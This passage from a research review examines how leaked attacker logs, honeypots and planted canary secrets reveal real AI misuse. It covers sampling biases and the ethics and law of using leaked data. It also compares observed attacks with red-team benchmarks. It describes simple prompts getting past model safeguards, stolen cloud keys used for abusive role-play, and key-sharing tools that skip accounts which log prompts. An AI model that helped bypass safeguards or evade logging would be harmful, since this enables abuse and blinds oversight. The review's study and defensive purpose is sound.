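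An account entered the study only if Anthropic flagged it, investigated it and had enough detail to match it to attack techniques. The probabilities of passing each stage multiply, so a 38% relative increase in each would produce the whole factor of 2.6. Increases of that size are plausible, because investigators who had learned to recognise break-ins might give those accounts priority and write longer summaries of them.

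Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk people, using lessons from this study and others. Changes based on this study probably came too late to affect its data, which end in March 2026, but they could affect the next year's figures and make a further rise harder to interpret.

Between the two periods, the development of attack tools fell by 12% and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues take such changes in technique as a sign that more people were using Claude inside victims' networks, but a detection system that had become better at noticing break-ins would produce the same pattern.

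Some of the rise is probably real. If higher-risk accounts were at first as likely to be captured as the others, and later 1.5 times as likely, their true share would have risen from 33% to 46%. Anthropic could check how much of the rise is real by running one version of its detectors on random samples of accounts from both periods, with staff scoring the results without knowing which period each account came from.

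### Who gets into the sample

Attackers who leave their files exposed for longer are easier to find. If a researcher scans the internet every 30 days, a server that stays open for 30 days will be online during a scan, while one that is open for a single day has a one in 30 chance of being scanned. Recovered logs therefore probably over-represent long operations. They may also over-represent unskilled attackers, but this is less certain because the operators of the sophisticated Hephaestus toolkit left files behind too.

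Which prompts leak also depends on where people send them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists three AI hosting companies that acknowledged incidents in November 2026. At Together AI, a coding agent accidentally published an access token, which someone used to download stored prompt samples. The affected requests went to three models, mostly on four days in June and July. At Phala, an attacker took over a server and could read requests to one DeepSeek model for about 18 days. A researcher who obtained both sets of prompts would learn about some users of four Chinese models on certain dates, but nothing about people who use ChatGPT or Claude.

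Price can also skew the sample. Cornelißen describes a marketplace that passes each request to the cheapest seller. Some sellers offered models at low prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent. So customers who wanted the lowest price were more likely to have their prompts exposed, and they may differ from people who pay an AI company directly.

An AI company's detectors find the kinds of misuse their designers looked for. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study had all broken its rules on cyber misuse, so the study can't show how common hacking is compared with fraud or propaganda. A change in what companies search for can also cause a sudden jump in reports, as Amazon's scanning of training data did in NCMEC's totals.

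People who run a model on their own computer leave no record with any AI company. In Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, one person gave up on a model with safeguards and moved to one without them, which completed the task. The first model's records would have ended with a refusal. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a count, taken over nearly a year, of 152,137 internet-facing addresses running Ollama, a program for hosting one's own models. That count leaves out computers that can't be reached from the internet.

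Log deletion can make AI use appear to start later in an operation than it did. Claude Code deletes logs after 30 days by default, so someone who recovers a machine at the end of a six-month operation may find only the last month. Those logs might show an agent sorting stolen data. If the agent had also helped choose the victims months earlier, that record would be gone, and AI would seem to have played no part in the planning.

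Even a complete log doesn't show the rate of misuse, because it doesn't record the total number of users. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines 1,901 AI incidents and links more of them to OpenAI than to any company in its sample of firms that file reports with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI has a huge number of users and attracts heavy news coverage, so this count doesn't show that its products are unusually easy to misuse. According to the study, incident databases also miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. Changes over time also need to be compared with user numbers. If reported cases double while users triple, reported cases per user fall by a third.

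Police look for crimes they can prove, so they are more likely to seize a collection of illegal images than the files of a propaganda campaign that may have broken no law. A gang member with a grudge will leak chats that hurt the gang's leader. Commercial interests affect which cases security vendors and AI companies publish. Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' analyses for evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

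Relying on logs from careless attackers may make criminals look less capable than they are, while the search for publicity may have the opposite effect. Nobody has measured either bias, so there is no basis for assuming that they cancel out.

### When a sample contains no cases

Researchers often report finding no examples of some kind of misuse. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, known as the rule of three. If none of 1,000 sessions involves a certain crime, the researcher can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 0.3% of such sessions. Kaur's limit of 0.57% for a test with 520 prompts comes from the same calculation.

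The rule holds only if the researcher would notice every case in the log. If the chance of noticing each case is d, the limit becomes 3/(n·d). With 1,000 sessions and a d of one in ten, the limit rises from 0.3% to 3%. When d is zero there is no limit, because the researcher would find nothing however common the crime was.

Black Basta's 200,000 chat messages are too old to include attacks run by today's coding agents. A search for such attacks would find none, and applying the rule of three to that result would misleadingly put their share below one in 66,000.

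### Decoys

A decoy server, or honeypot, is a fake service that records whoever tries to use or attack it. Researchers who run one can collect logs without waiting for an attacker to leak them, and they know exactly when recording began and what it covered. But they see only people who find the decoy and mistake it for a real service.

Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, built a decoy called Ollure that imitates an unprotected Ollama server. They ran four copies, two on a commercial cloud in Germany and two on a university network. At each location, one copy gave fixed replies and the other could remember a visitor's earlier requests, do simple sums and repeat words. Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

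About 79% of the interactions were only queries about which models or software the server had. Nearly 56,000 contained or should have contained a prompt, and Elzer and colleagues sorted these by content. The table combines some of their categories.

| Content | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 31,703 |
| Repeating or reversing text | 7,223 |
| Questions about the model or server | 4,148 |
| Greetings | 2,988 |
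| General knowledge and creative writing | 2,008 |
| Programming | 51 |
| Requests for harmful content, such as drug recipes | 19 |
| Everything else | 7,679 |

Most visitors seem to have been checking whether the server worked. A few went further and tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software or download models with their safeguards removed (501 requests). One tried to create a chatbot that would recruit students for a supposed AI research group. Some of the 2,793 addresses belonged to legitimate services that scan the whole internet, so the total is not a count of attackers.

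The 19 harmful prompts, about one in 2,900, are poor evidence that people rarely misuse open AI servers. Ollure sent canned replies instead of running a language model, so someone who wanted a working drug recipe or help with a scam would soon have noticed and left. Half of the visits to the basic decoys involved at most two requests.

Ollure also shows two ways to misapply the rule of three. No visitor used the function for copying a model. Dividing three by the 290,887 interactions suggests a rate below one in 97,000, but the interactions were not independent, since a single address sent one decoy 63,690 requests. Dividing by the 2,793 addresses instead gives a better limit of about one in 930. Elzer and colleagues also saw nobody use the server's AI to attack a third party, but even the limit of one in 930 is meaningless there, because a server without a model could not have helped with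 such an attack.

The security company Permiso used a decoy with real models. Attackers had previously stolen its clients' access to AI models on Amazon's cloud, but none of these clients had been recording prompts, so nobody knew what the attackers wanted. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes how, in June 2024, the company set up an account that recorded prompts and left its access key in a public code repository, as some clients had done by accident. People tried to use the key within minutes.

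For six weeks, attackers on twelve networks kept trying to use the account. Requests from one network then surged, and over two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful requests. Almost all were for sexual role-play, and a small proportion involved child sexual abuse. The models' safeguards had not stopped them. Nearly all the requests came from one internet address, apparently that of a chatbot service using stolen access to serve its own customers. Amazon shut off the access about 35 hours after the surge began.

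The result depends heavily on whether one counts messages, operators or customers. Nearly 100% of the messages were sexual, but almost all came through one operator, and the decoy shows little about what other operators would have done with the account. The number of customers is also unknown, because one internet address could have carried the conversations of thousands of people.

The more careful attackers probably also avoided Permiso's decoy. The most popular program for sharing stolen keys checks whether an account records prompts and, by default, skips accounts that do. Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* describes that check as a usual step in such thefts. Permiso had to record prompts to learn anything, so attackers who made the check were very unlikely to end up in its sample.

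Another security company got a similar result. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that about 95% of the content the company analysed from stolen model access was role-play. This makes it less likely that Permiso caught one very unusual operator by chance. But both companies could still be wrong about how people use stolen access if careful attackers are missing from both collections.

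Later decoys suggest that the trade has become more organised. Cohen and Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days and linked some of them to a marketplace that resold access to other people's AI servers. The decoy's records would never show the buyers' own addresses.

### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, chief research officer of Dragos, studied leaks from the customer's side. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services to see whether anyone would read them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached and that some services ignored customers' privacy settings.

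Each prompt contained links and login details that existed nowhere else, including working keys to empty Amazon accounts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that if someone used a key, Moore's team knew the prompt had leaked and could tell which model and privacy setting it had been sent with. None of the three providers knew about the theft until Dragos told them.

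In the largest breach, attackers took every request that the team sent during a few short periods in late October. Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026) reports that these requests contained a couple of hundred Amazon keys and that the attackers tried some of them within hours. Researchers rarely get such a direct measurement of s, the chance of entering a sample. If there were 200 requests and they count as independent, we can say with 95% confidence that the attackers were copying at least 98.5% of the traffic at those times. Anyone who later obtained the stolen prompts could treat them as a nearly complete record of what that provider's customers sent in those periods.

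The study doesn't measure how many customers misused AI, because Moore's team wrote the prompts itself. It also misses thieves who read a prompt but don't use the key. Someone looking for business secrets, for example, might have no interest in an Amazon account. An unused key therefore doesn't prove that a provider is safe.

A triggered secret is strong evidence that something read the prompt, but it may not show why. Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to many AI providers, then announced its response to the findings. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that after this announcement, the Chinese company MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and visited them automatically. MiniMax also said it had found no sign that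 prompts or replies had reached third parties.

Automatic monitoring can't explain everything Dragos saw. KBY Technologies reports that somebody posted one secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy. A login attempt with a stolen key is also much harder to explain innocently than a visit to a link.

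In response to the study, OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 services from its list of those that don't store prompts, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed some of the services only as a precaution, so 125 is not the number that leaked. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three dropped providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

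### Capture–recapture

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count how many of the fish in it have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of it should be about the same as the marked share of the whole lake. The total is then:

N ≈ n₁n₂/m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both. Researchers can apply the formula to two lists of attackers. If an AI company has identified 60 attackers and a security company 50, with ten on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 10 = 300. The companies know of 100 between them, which leaves an estimated 200 undetected.

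Counting the overlap requires recognising the same attacker on both lists, which is difficult when companies withhold names. If the researchers missed five of the ten matches, their estimate would double from 300 to 600.

A bigger problem is dependence, where being on one list makes an attacker more or less likely to be on the other. This can happen even if the companies never share information. Suppose there are 1,000 attackers, 200 careless and 800 careful, and each company independently finds half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Each list will have about 140 names, with 52 on both. The formula gives 377 attackers, little more than a third of the true number, because both companies are more likely to find the careless ones.

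Shared sources have the same effect. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two public databases, one with 1,460 AI incidents and the other with 9,218, and concludes that they probably draw on many of the same news sources. An incident may appear in both simply because it had a lot of press coverage. For instance, Krebs on Security (2024) reported on Permiso's decoy and did not discover the chatbot service independently. Even stolen data from different companies can share a source. KBY Technologies reports that one attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers in the Dragos study at the same time.

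Dependence can also make an estimate too high. If an AI company bans attackers before they break into anything, those attackers may be less likely to leave logs on a hacked server. The two lists would then overlap very little, and the estimate would include many attackers who don't exist.

Elzer and colleagues' figures can be used to test for dependence. The two basic decoys recorded 1,799 addresses and the two more responsive ones recorded 1,859. There were 2,793 addresses in all, so 865 must have appeared at both types. The formula gives about 3,870 addresses used to look for such servers, of which nearly 1,100 reached none of the decoys.

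If the estimate of 3,870 addresses were right and visits to the four decoys were independent, only about 22 addresses should have visited all four, but 231 (8.27%) did. Some addresses were evidently scanning much more of the internet than others, so the estimate is probably too low. It also counts addresses rather than attackers, and one attacker can use many addresses.

With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly some of them depend on one another and adjust the total. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using capture–recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents and tests the method on synthetic data. Researchers use similar methods for other hidden events. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses data on which reporting systems recorded each known incident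 to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded.

All these methods infer the missing cases from the known ones. They can allow for attackers who are hard to catch, but not for those who could never have appeared on any of the lists. However many lists it used, the estimate would leave out someone who runs a model at home on a computer that no researcher or police officer ever examines.

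## Ethics and law of using leaked data

Researchers could reduce some of these biases by collecting more leaked databases and comparing them. But every copy puts private material about victims, customers and attackers in one more place, and hardly any of these people agreed to take part in research.

### Arguments for and against

*Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin* (Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues, 2017) examines how researchers justify using data from a break-in, an accidental disclosure or an insider's leak. The broadest justification is the public interest. Europol, for example, identified 3,500 criminals among the clients of a Panamanian law firm after someone leaked its files, and session logs found online showed that an attacker had used Claude against Mexican government systems. But an important subject doesn't justify every study of it. After journalists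 had reported what Muah.ai's users were asking for, a team that only wanted to confirm the story would have had a much weaker case for opening the same files.

Researchers also justify using leaked data by arguing that no other source has the information they need. Thomas had used leaked booter databases himself because nothing else reliably recorded which attacks the services' customers had ordered. The researchers Poor and Davidson considered the same argument after hackers published the whole database of Patreon, a crowdfunding site they were studying. Data & Society's *The Ethics of Using Hacked Data* describes how they disagreed at first. One thought the data was now public, like a newspaper archive, while the other listed ethical tests that using it would fail. They decided against using the data because they could collect what they needed from Patreon's public pages, without the risk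 of seeing private messages.

Abramova and Böhme (2023), in *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach*, give reason to doubt another defence, that the harm has already happened. They surveyed 104 customers of Ledger, a maker of devices for storing cryptocurrency, about a year after someone had posted its customer list online. Thirty-three had received blackmail or threats to disclose their data. Ten had lost money, though only four thought the breach was a likely cause. People who had suffered may have been more willing to respond, so these shares may be too high for Ledger's customers as a whole. Still, much of the harm came from what criminals did with the list after it was posted.

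A better version of this defence is that careful research adds no harm, since criminals already have the data and the researcher identifies nobody. This is persuasive for a count of attack commands, but it fails for CSAM because each viewing is considered further abuse of the child.

The hardest objection to answer is that the people in leaked data did not consent to its use. Researchers reply that members of a criminal group would refuse, or would behave differently if they knew someone was watching. British criminologists' ethical rules allow covert research in some such cases. This reply is much weaker for the customers of a companion service, most of whom may have done nothing wrong. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) notes that researchers rarely get consent for using posts on Reddit or GitHub either, but the users of those sites chose to post in public.

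Research on leaked data can also harm people the leak has already hurt. Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Conundrums*, recount what happened after hackers exposed the users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs. Relationships broke down, some users went to prison in countries that ban homosexuality, and there were suicides. Researchers can lower the risk of further harm by removing names and publishing only totals, but they can't eliminate it, because a few ordinary details together may identify someone.

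Using stolen data may encourage more theft. A thief who plans to blackmail customers probably doesn't care whether a university later studies the files, but one who wants attention might. Researchers can limit this risk by never paying for data or asking a hacker for more. The risk hardly applies to a database that a company left open by mistake, since there may be no thief to reward.

Finally, a published study can make a stolen dataset look like an ordinary research resource. In some of the password studies that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, researchers defended using leaked passwords partly by pointing out that earlier studies had done the same. Researchers can best counter this by being open about where the data came from and why they needed it. Conferences can also attach a warning. *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (Ramirez, Yano and colleagues,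 2020) describes a study called Encore, which made people's browsers request possibly censored websites without their knowledge. The conference published the Encore paper with a statement that its programme committee could not endorse the work.

### What the ethical frameworks require

The usual reference in computer security is the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapts principles from medical research. Its four principles would require the following of a team studying a breached companion-chat database:

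- Respect for persons. The team should let people decide for themselves whether to take part. If it can't ask them, an ethics board, the committee that reviews research before it starts, has to protect their interests.
- Beneficence. The team should list the likely harms and benefits and reduce the harms, for instance by deleting e-mail addresses.
- Justice. The risks should not fall unfairly on one group. Gay users in countries that punish homosexuality would have far more to lose from a second leak than most other users.
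- Respect for law and public interest. The team should obey the law in every country concerned and be open about its methods.

These principles leave many practical questions unanswered, such as whether a team may quote a prompt. Ramirez and colleagues tried to answer such questions with a decision tree built from the ethical practices described in 101 security papers. It labels an action as permitted, prohibited, demanded or recommended, or as "gray" if there is no consensus.

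Thomas and colleagues ask researchers to identify everyone the work could affect, including the leaker and the researchers themselves. They argue that public availability doesn't make every use of data ethical, because a new analysis may identify people whom the original leak did not. They also say that an earlier study's approval doesn't cover a new study that does something different.

In *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?*, Ienca and Vayena (2021) start from the stricter position that research on hacked data is ethically problematic, and they allow exceptions only when a project meets six requirements. The benefits must outweigh the risks, and the data must be unavailable from any other source. Researchers must address consent, protect privacy and record where the data came from, and an ethics board must approve the project. Ienca told ETH News that researchers shouldn't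 judge for themselves whether they have met the other five requirements.

Waldek and colleagues used these six requirements to win approval from an Australian university for a study of two far-right websites, Iron March and Gab. Hackers had taken data on more than 1,500 accounts from Iron March and more than 40 million posts from Gab. The researchers argued that the data was unique because Iron March's users had talked without much fear of being watched, which extremists now rarely do. They also argued that asking for consent could do harm, because they would have to identify people first, and a message might draw someone who had left the movement back into it. The board waived the consent requirement.

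A team studying companion chats could make a similar argument about consent, since a user's partner might see the message asking for it. Whether the team could also claim that the data are unique would depend on the research question. Only the service's records can show how often it refused a request, but researchers could survey people about why they use such services.

Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, explain why thoughtful people can disagree about using leaked data. In an invented case, thieves publish all the data of a company whose AI matches applicants with jobs. Researchers have a copy and want to test the AI for racial and gender bias, but many applicants have asked everyone to delete the data.

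A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would say the researchers should go ahead, because the research could make the service fairer for its future users, who will far outnumber the people in the stolen data. A deontologist, who starts from duties and rights, would say they should not. On the Kantian version that Kohno and colleagues use, reading the applicants' files against their wishes treats them merely as a means of helping others. Asking for consent wouldn't solve the problem, because the researchers would have to use the stolen contact details to ask.

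Kohno and colleagues deliberately made this case simpler than real ones. In their version, a consequentialist can assume that the research will help. Counting abusive prompts to a real companion service, however, may not protect any child, so a consequentialist could reasonably refuse to study the chats. The argument from rights is also less clear, because any real children in the pictures have rights too, and a user who made such pictures has a weak claim to keep that secret. But researchers can't find those users without searching everyone else's chats.

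### What researchers report

Thomas and colleagues compared 28 studies and found a separate ethics section in 12 of them (43%). They chose the studies partly because the papers discussed ethics, so the share among all studies of leaked data was probably lower. Twenty-four of the 28 didn't mention an ethics board, and two reported being exempt from review. The other two had approval, but only because they also included a survey or other work with people.

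*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reviews all 1,154 papers that four leading security conferences published in 2024. Of these, 839 (73%) didn't discuss ethics, 270 had a separate section on it and 45 discussed it elsewhere. Only 36 named the Menlo Report, which the US government has since archived without a replacement. These figures can't show whether practice has improved since 2017, because most of the papers didn't involve leaked data and many were theoretical.

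Their results show that researchers are much more likely to discuss ethics when they think they are studying people. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (21%). A team working with leaked logs never meets the people in them, so it may conclude that its work has no human subjects. Both exemptions that Thomas and colleagues found were granted on the grounds that there were no human subjects or personal information, although the studies measured human behaviour and the data probably included e-mail addresses.

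USENIX Security, one of the four conferences, published ethics guidelines and required its 2025 papers to discuss ethics. A team submitting a study of leaked chats would have had to defend its choice of data to reviewers. However, companies such as Cisco Talos, Gambit Security and CloudSEK publish most of the research on attackers' session logs themselves, so no conference committee has to approve it. One industry researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that companies usually have no ethics department to consult. The researcher's team got an ethics review only by working with a university.

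### What the law restricts

A leaked dataset can fall under the laws of several countries, including those where the people in it live, where it was stored and where the researchers work. Thomas and colleagues summarised the main legal risks in 2017, but researchers would need current legal advice on each.

Possessing sexual images of children was a crime in the United States, Britain and Germany, generally with no exemption for research. Countries have differed more over AI-generated images. In the United States, the judge in the Anderegg case dismissed a charge of privately possessing images that showed no real child, while the IWF has classed AI-generated images as criminal under UK law. Researchers can't safely rely on more lenient treatment of AI-generated images, because they may be unable to tell whether the child in a picture is real.

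Computer-misuse laws can forbid unauthorised access even if nothing technical prevents it, so accessing an exposed database may be illegal. In 2010 a group discovered that an AT&T web service revealed iPad owners' e-mail addresses. They collected 114,000 of them and passed them to a news site without telling AT&T. One man received a 41-month prison sentence, but an appeals court later overturned his conviction because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state. Thomas and colleagues call the work unethical, partly because the group took far more data than it needed to prove the flaw.

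In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy protects people who look for security flaws in order to get them fixed, so it would give less protection to someone who copied a million chats to study what users wanted.

Ienca told ETH News that scientists may generally analyse data that a hacker has already published if they had no part in the hack. In some places, saving a copy might count as possessing stolen property, though he knew of no scientist who had been charged for it. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 made it an offence to knowingly obtain or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it, with a defence for acting in the public interest.

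The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers leaked personal data but makes allowances for research. For example, Abramova and Böhme, who work in Austria, recruited survey participants by e-mailing addresses from the Ledger leak. They couldn't ask for consent before using an address, so they relied on the public interest as their legal basis and on the GDPR's research safeguards. They deleted everything in the leaked file except the e-mail addresses, then asked for consent at the start of the survey. Six people demanded that they erase an address, and 11 objected to its use.

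Researchers would need a stronger justification to use sexual chats under European, British and Australian law, which gives extra protection to information about a person's sex life. According to Waldek and colleagues, the law in the United States and Canada often treats online data as public, so researchers there may not need an ethics review. The same project could therefore need an ethics board's approval in Melbourne but not in Boston.

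Duties to report crimes vary too. In Britain it may be an offence not to report terrorist activity, even if a researcher comes across it by chance. The US duty to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC applies to online companies. A university may have no such duty but still have no right to keep the images.

### A companion-chat database

Suppose a journalist offers a university team in Austria a database stolen from a companion service. It contains e-mail addresses, sexual prompts, the service's replies and links to generated pictures, some of which may be CSAM. The team wants to know what share of users asked for sexual role-play involving children and how often the service refused.

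The team should not accept the file yet. If it contains CSAM, taking a copy could be a crime even if nobody opens it. The team should first show a written plan to its ethics board, data protection officer and lawyers. It should also ask whether the police, or another body with legal authority to handle such images, would remove the pictures and links, which the team doesn't need because its research question is about text. If nobody with that authority will screen the data, the team should refuse the file.

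After screening, the team could view the text of a random sample of chats, with a date and a random number for each account. Random numbers are safer than hashes, since anyone with a list of e-mail addresses could hash each one and look for matches. Some users will have typed names or phone numbers, so software should mask these before anyone reads the chats. The lawyers must also approve the text itself, because some countries ban written sexual material about children. Reading it may be distressing, so the team could copy the time limits and mental-health checks that Waldek and colleagues adopted.

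The chats should stay on an encrypted drive that the team uses only offline, and the team should set a date for deleting them. Abramova and Böhme kept the addresses they used on a drive in a vault and deleted them when the survey ended. But deletion makes it harder to answer critics, which is why the researchers in the job-matching case had to keep their copy. A compromise is to delete the chats and keep the label given to each one. Critics could then check the arithmetic, but not whether the chats were labeled correctly.

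The team should not quote anything word for word. Other copies of the database may be circulating, and anyone who has one could search for a quoted sentence and find the user's e-mail address. Waldek and colleagues planned to paraphrase or redact any quotation they couldn't avoid. An invented example would be safer still, as long as it is labelled as invented.

A researcher who finds an image that the screening missed should stop, note where it is and contact the police through someone the team has chosen in advance. Copying the image or emailing it to a colleague could be another offence.

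Text is harder to judge. The team should decide beforehand which chats to report, such as those in which a user identifies a real child and claims to have access to that child. Reporting every fictional scene would make the urgent cases harder to find. The body that screened the data should keep the list linking random numbers to e-mail addresses, so that police could trace a dangerous user without the researchers learning who it was.

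The team could share its totals, labelling rules and software, but not the chats. Under these conditions, the study could meet Ienca and Vayena's requirements, because no outside source records both the requests and the refusals. A team that only wanted to see what people say to such chatbots would struggle to meet those requirements.

### Attackers' papers and notice to victims

An attacker's files may include private papers unrelated to the attack, such as the résumé in the OALABS logs. It was reasonable to use the résumé as evidence of who the intruder was, and it would be reasonable to give it to the police. But readers don't need his name or work history to understand how he used Claude.

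Thomas and colleagues argue that suspects keep their rights to privacy, a fair trial and the presumption of innocence. They give the example of the Philippines, where suspected drug users and dealers were murdered in 2016 and data from an online drug market could have put people in danger. Mistakes are also easy to make because recovered logs can include the work of innocent developers and testers.

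Victims usually benefit from learning that someone has their data. CloudSEK and The DFIR Report contacted affected organisations, which could then change passwords and fix the flaws. Using stolen contact details to warn victims is also easier to defend than using them for research, since the warning helps the people whose details were stolen.

Individuals are harder to warn safely. Abramova and Böhme sent about 31,600 invitations, and some recipients tried to check that the researchers were real. Such a message might annoy a Ledger customer, but one about a sexual chatbot could expose its recipient to anyone who shares the mailbox. Letting people check for themselves would be better. Have I Been Pwned, for example, reveals personal information only to people who have shown they control the email address.

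### Publishing prompts and checking results

A log may contain a prompt that got past a model's safeguards, and publishing that prompt could help other people do the same. Malware researchers have long faced a similar problem. After someone released the code of Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices, many copies appeared. One team analysed 151 pieces of malware and published measurements of the code but not the code itself.

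Researchers who find a working prompt could publish the kind of request, which model answered it and when, and send the full prompt to the model's developer. Waiting for a fix before publishing the prompt is sensible but may not be enough, because the same prompt might work on other models, including downloadable ones that people run at home and never update.

Withholding prompts and chats makes a study harder to check. Some researchers have republished leaked forum databases, including private information, so that others can repeat their work. Thomas and colleagues object that criminals can download these copies too. They suggest sharing data under a legal agreement, letting other researchers visit the institution that holds it, or having that institution run the other researchers' software and send back the results.

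An independent archive can also give other researchers access to the data. Waldek and colleagues got the Gab data from Distributed Denial of Secrets, which gives the full files only to journalists and researchers whose identity it has checked. They won't share their copy, but another team can apply to the same archive. This wouldn't work for a database that may contain CSAM, because the archive would have no right to hold it. In that case, a second team could label the same sample independently before anyone deletes it, and both teams could publish how often they agreed.

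## How the evidence compares with red-team assumptions

Operator logs can be used to check safety testing, because they record how some people misused AI, which red teams otherwise have to guess. This is one benefit that could justify the drawbacks of using the logs.

### The argument before the logs

Security researchers had already debated whether tests resembled real attacks on older kinds of AI, such as programs that recognise phishing websites. In many academic papers, researchers attacked these programs by computing gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use much simpler tactics, and that security staff had therefore given defences against elaborate attacks a low priority.

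Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) found no gradient-based attack in the AI Incident Database, so they asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. The detector had given uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone. Most were web pages unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that people had known about for decades.

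This is good evidence that old tricks still worked, but weaker evidence that nobody used gradients, because a page that fooled the detector completely would have been classified as harmless and left out of the doubtful cases. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" attributes the gap between academic research and real attacks to cost. Academic papers usually measure an attack's cost by the number of queries it sends to the model. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. An attacker in a hurry would prefer the third-placed team's method. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money.

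*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, adds that researchers often study a model in isolation when in practice it is one part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, repeats the observation that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

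*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for a similar gap in 191 cases of generative AI misuse reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used a tool's ordinary abilities, for example to imitate a politician's voice. Almost all the attacks on AI systems themselves were demonstrations by researchers. The two exceptions were a tool meant to stop companies from scraping artists' work and a chatbot that gave users uncensored content.

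The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), make money from products and services (21%) and commit fraud (18%). Cyberattacks made up 1.2%, or only three of the 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal. The percentages are shares of pairings rather than cases because one case could involve several tactics.

Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that news coverage may have shaped these results. An AI impersonation of a politician is more newsworthy than a hacker who wants help with a script, and the hacker has every reason to keep quiet. Anthropic alone later studied 832 of the accounts it had banned for cyber misuse in a single year.

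### Elaborate prompts and single questions

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) explains that HarmBench, a standard benchmark, measures whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests under adversarial pressure. Testers apply this pressure by rewording or disguising requests, often using software to generate the attacks.

The recovered logs contain few elaborate prompts. Cisco Talos found no sophisticated disguises, and simple approaches got past the models' safeguards in most of its cases. The logs are strong evidence that simple approaches often work, because they include the models' replies. They are much weaker evidence that elaborate prompts are rare, because people who write such prompts may also be careful enough to keep their logs from being leaked or seized.

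Apruzzese and colleagues' argument about cost applies here too. Attackers have no reason to work on a clever prompt while a plain one succeeds. If developers block the plain ones, some attackers will give up and some will move to a model without safeguards, but others may start using the techniques that red teams practise now. So elaborate prompts are worth testing, as long as testers also try plain requests in realistic settings. HarmBench partly does this by including requests set in a realistic story or personal situation.

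Many tests also consist of single questions. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes scoring the model by the share of cybersecurity questions and 40 hacking puzzles it solved in one response, although Amazon also ran studies with human experts.

Real intrusions take much longer, as the Mexican and Hephaestus cases showed. In one of the Talos cases, the model delivered a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic and only then began to object, more and more strongly, to building it. A tester who scored only the last reply would record a refusal and miss that the person had received the tool earlier in the session.

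Single-question tests suit image generators better, because one prompt can produce an abusive picture. HarmBench uses a language model to judge each answer and counts a harmful one as a success for the attacker. That also makes sense for image generators, because when someone asks for a sexual image of a real person, the image itself is already a large part of the harm.

In fraud and hacking, getting a harmful reply from a model is only one step, and many attacks in the recovered logs failed at a later step. A refusal also doesn't prove that the target is safe, because the covert campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

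Critics of red teaming have made related complaints. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teams look for flaws in a finished model when they should examine the whole system and the people around it, starting with the decision to build it. Friedler and colleagues, cited in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), studied a public red-teaming event at a 2023 hacker conference and concluded that red teaming cannot properly assess harms that arise once people use AI in society.

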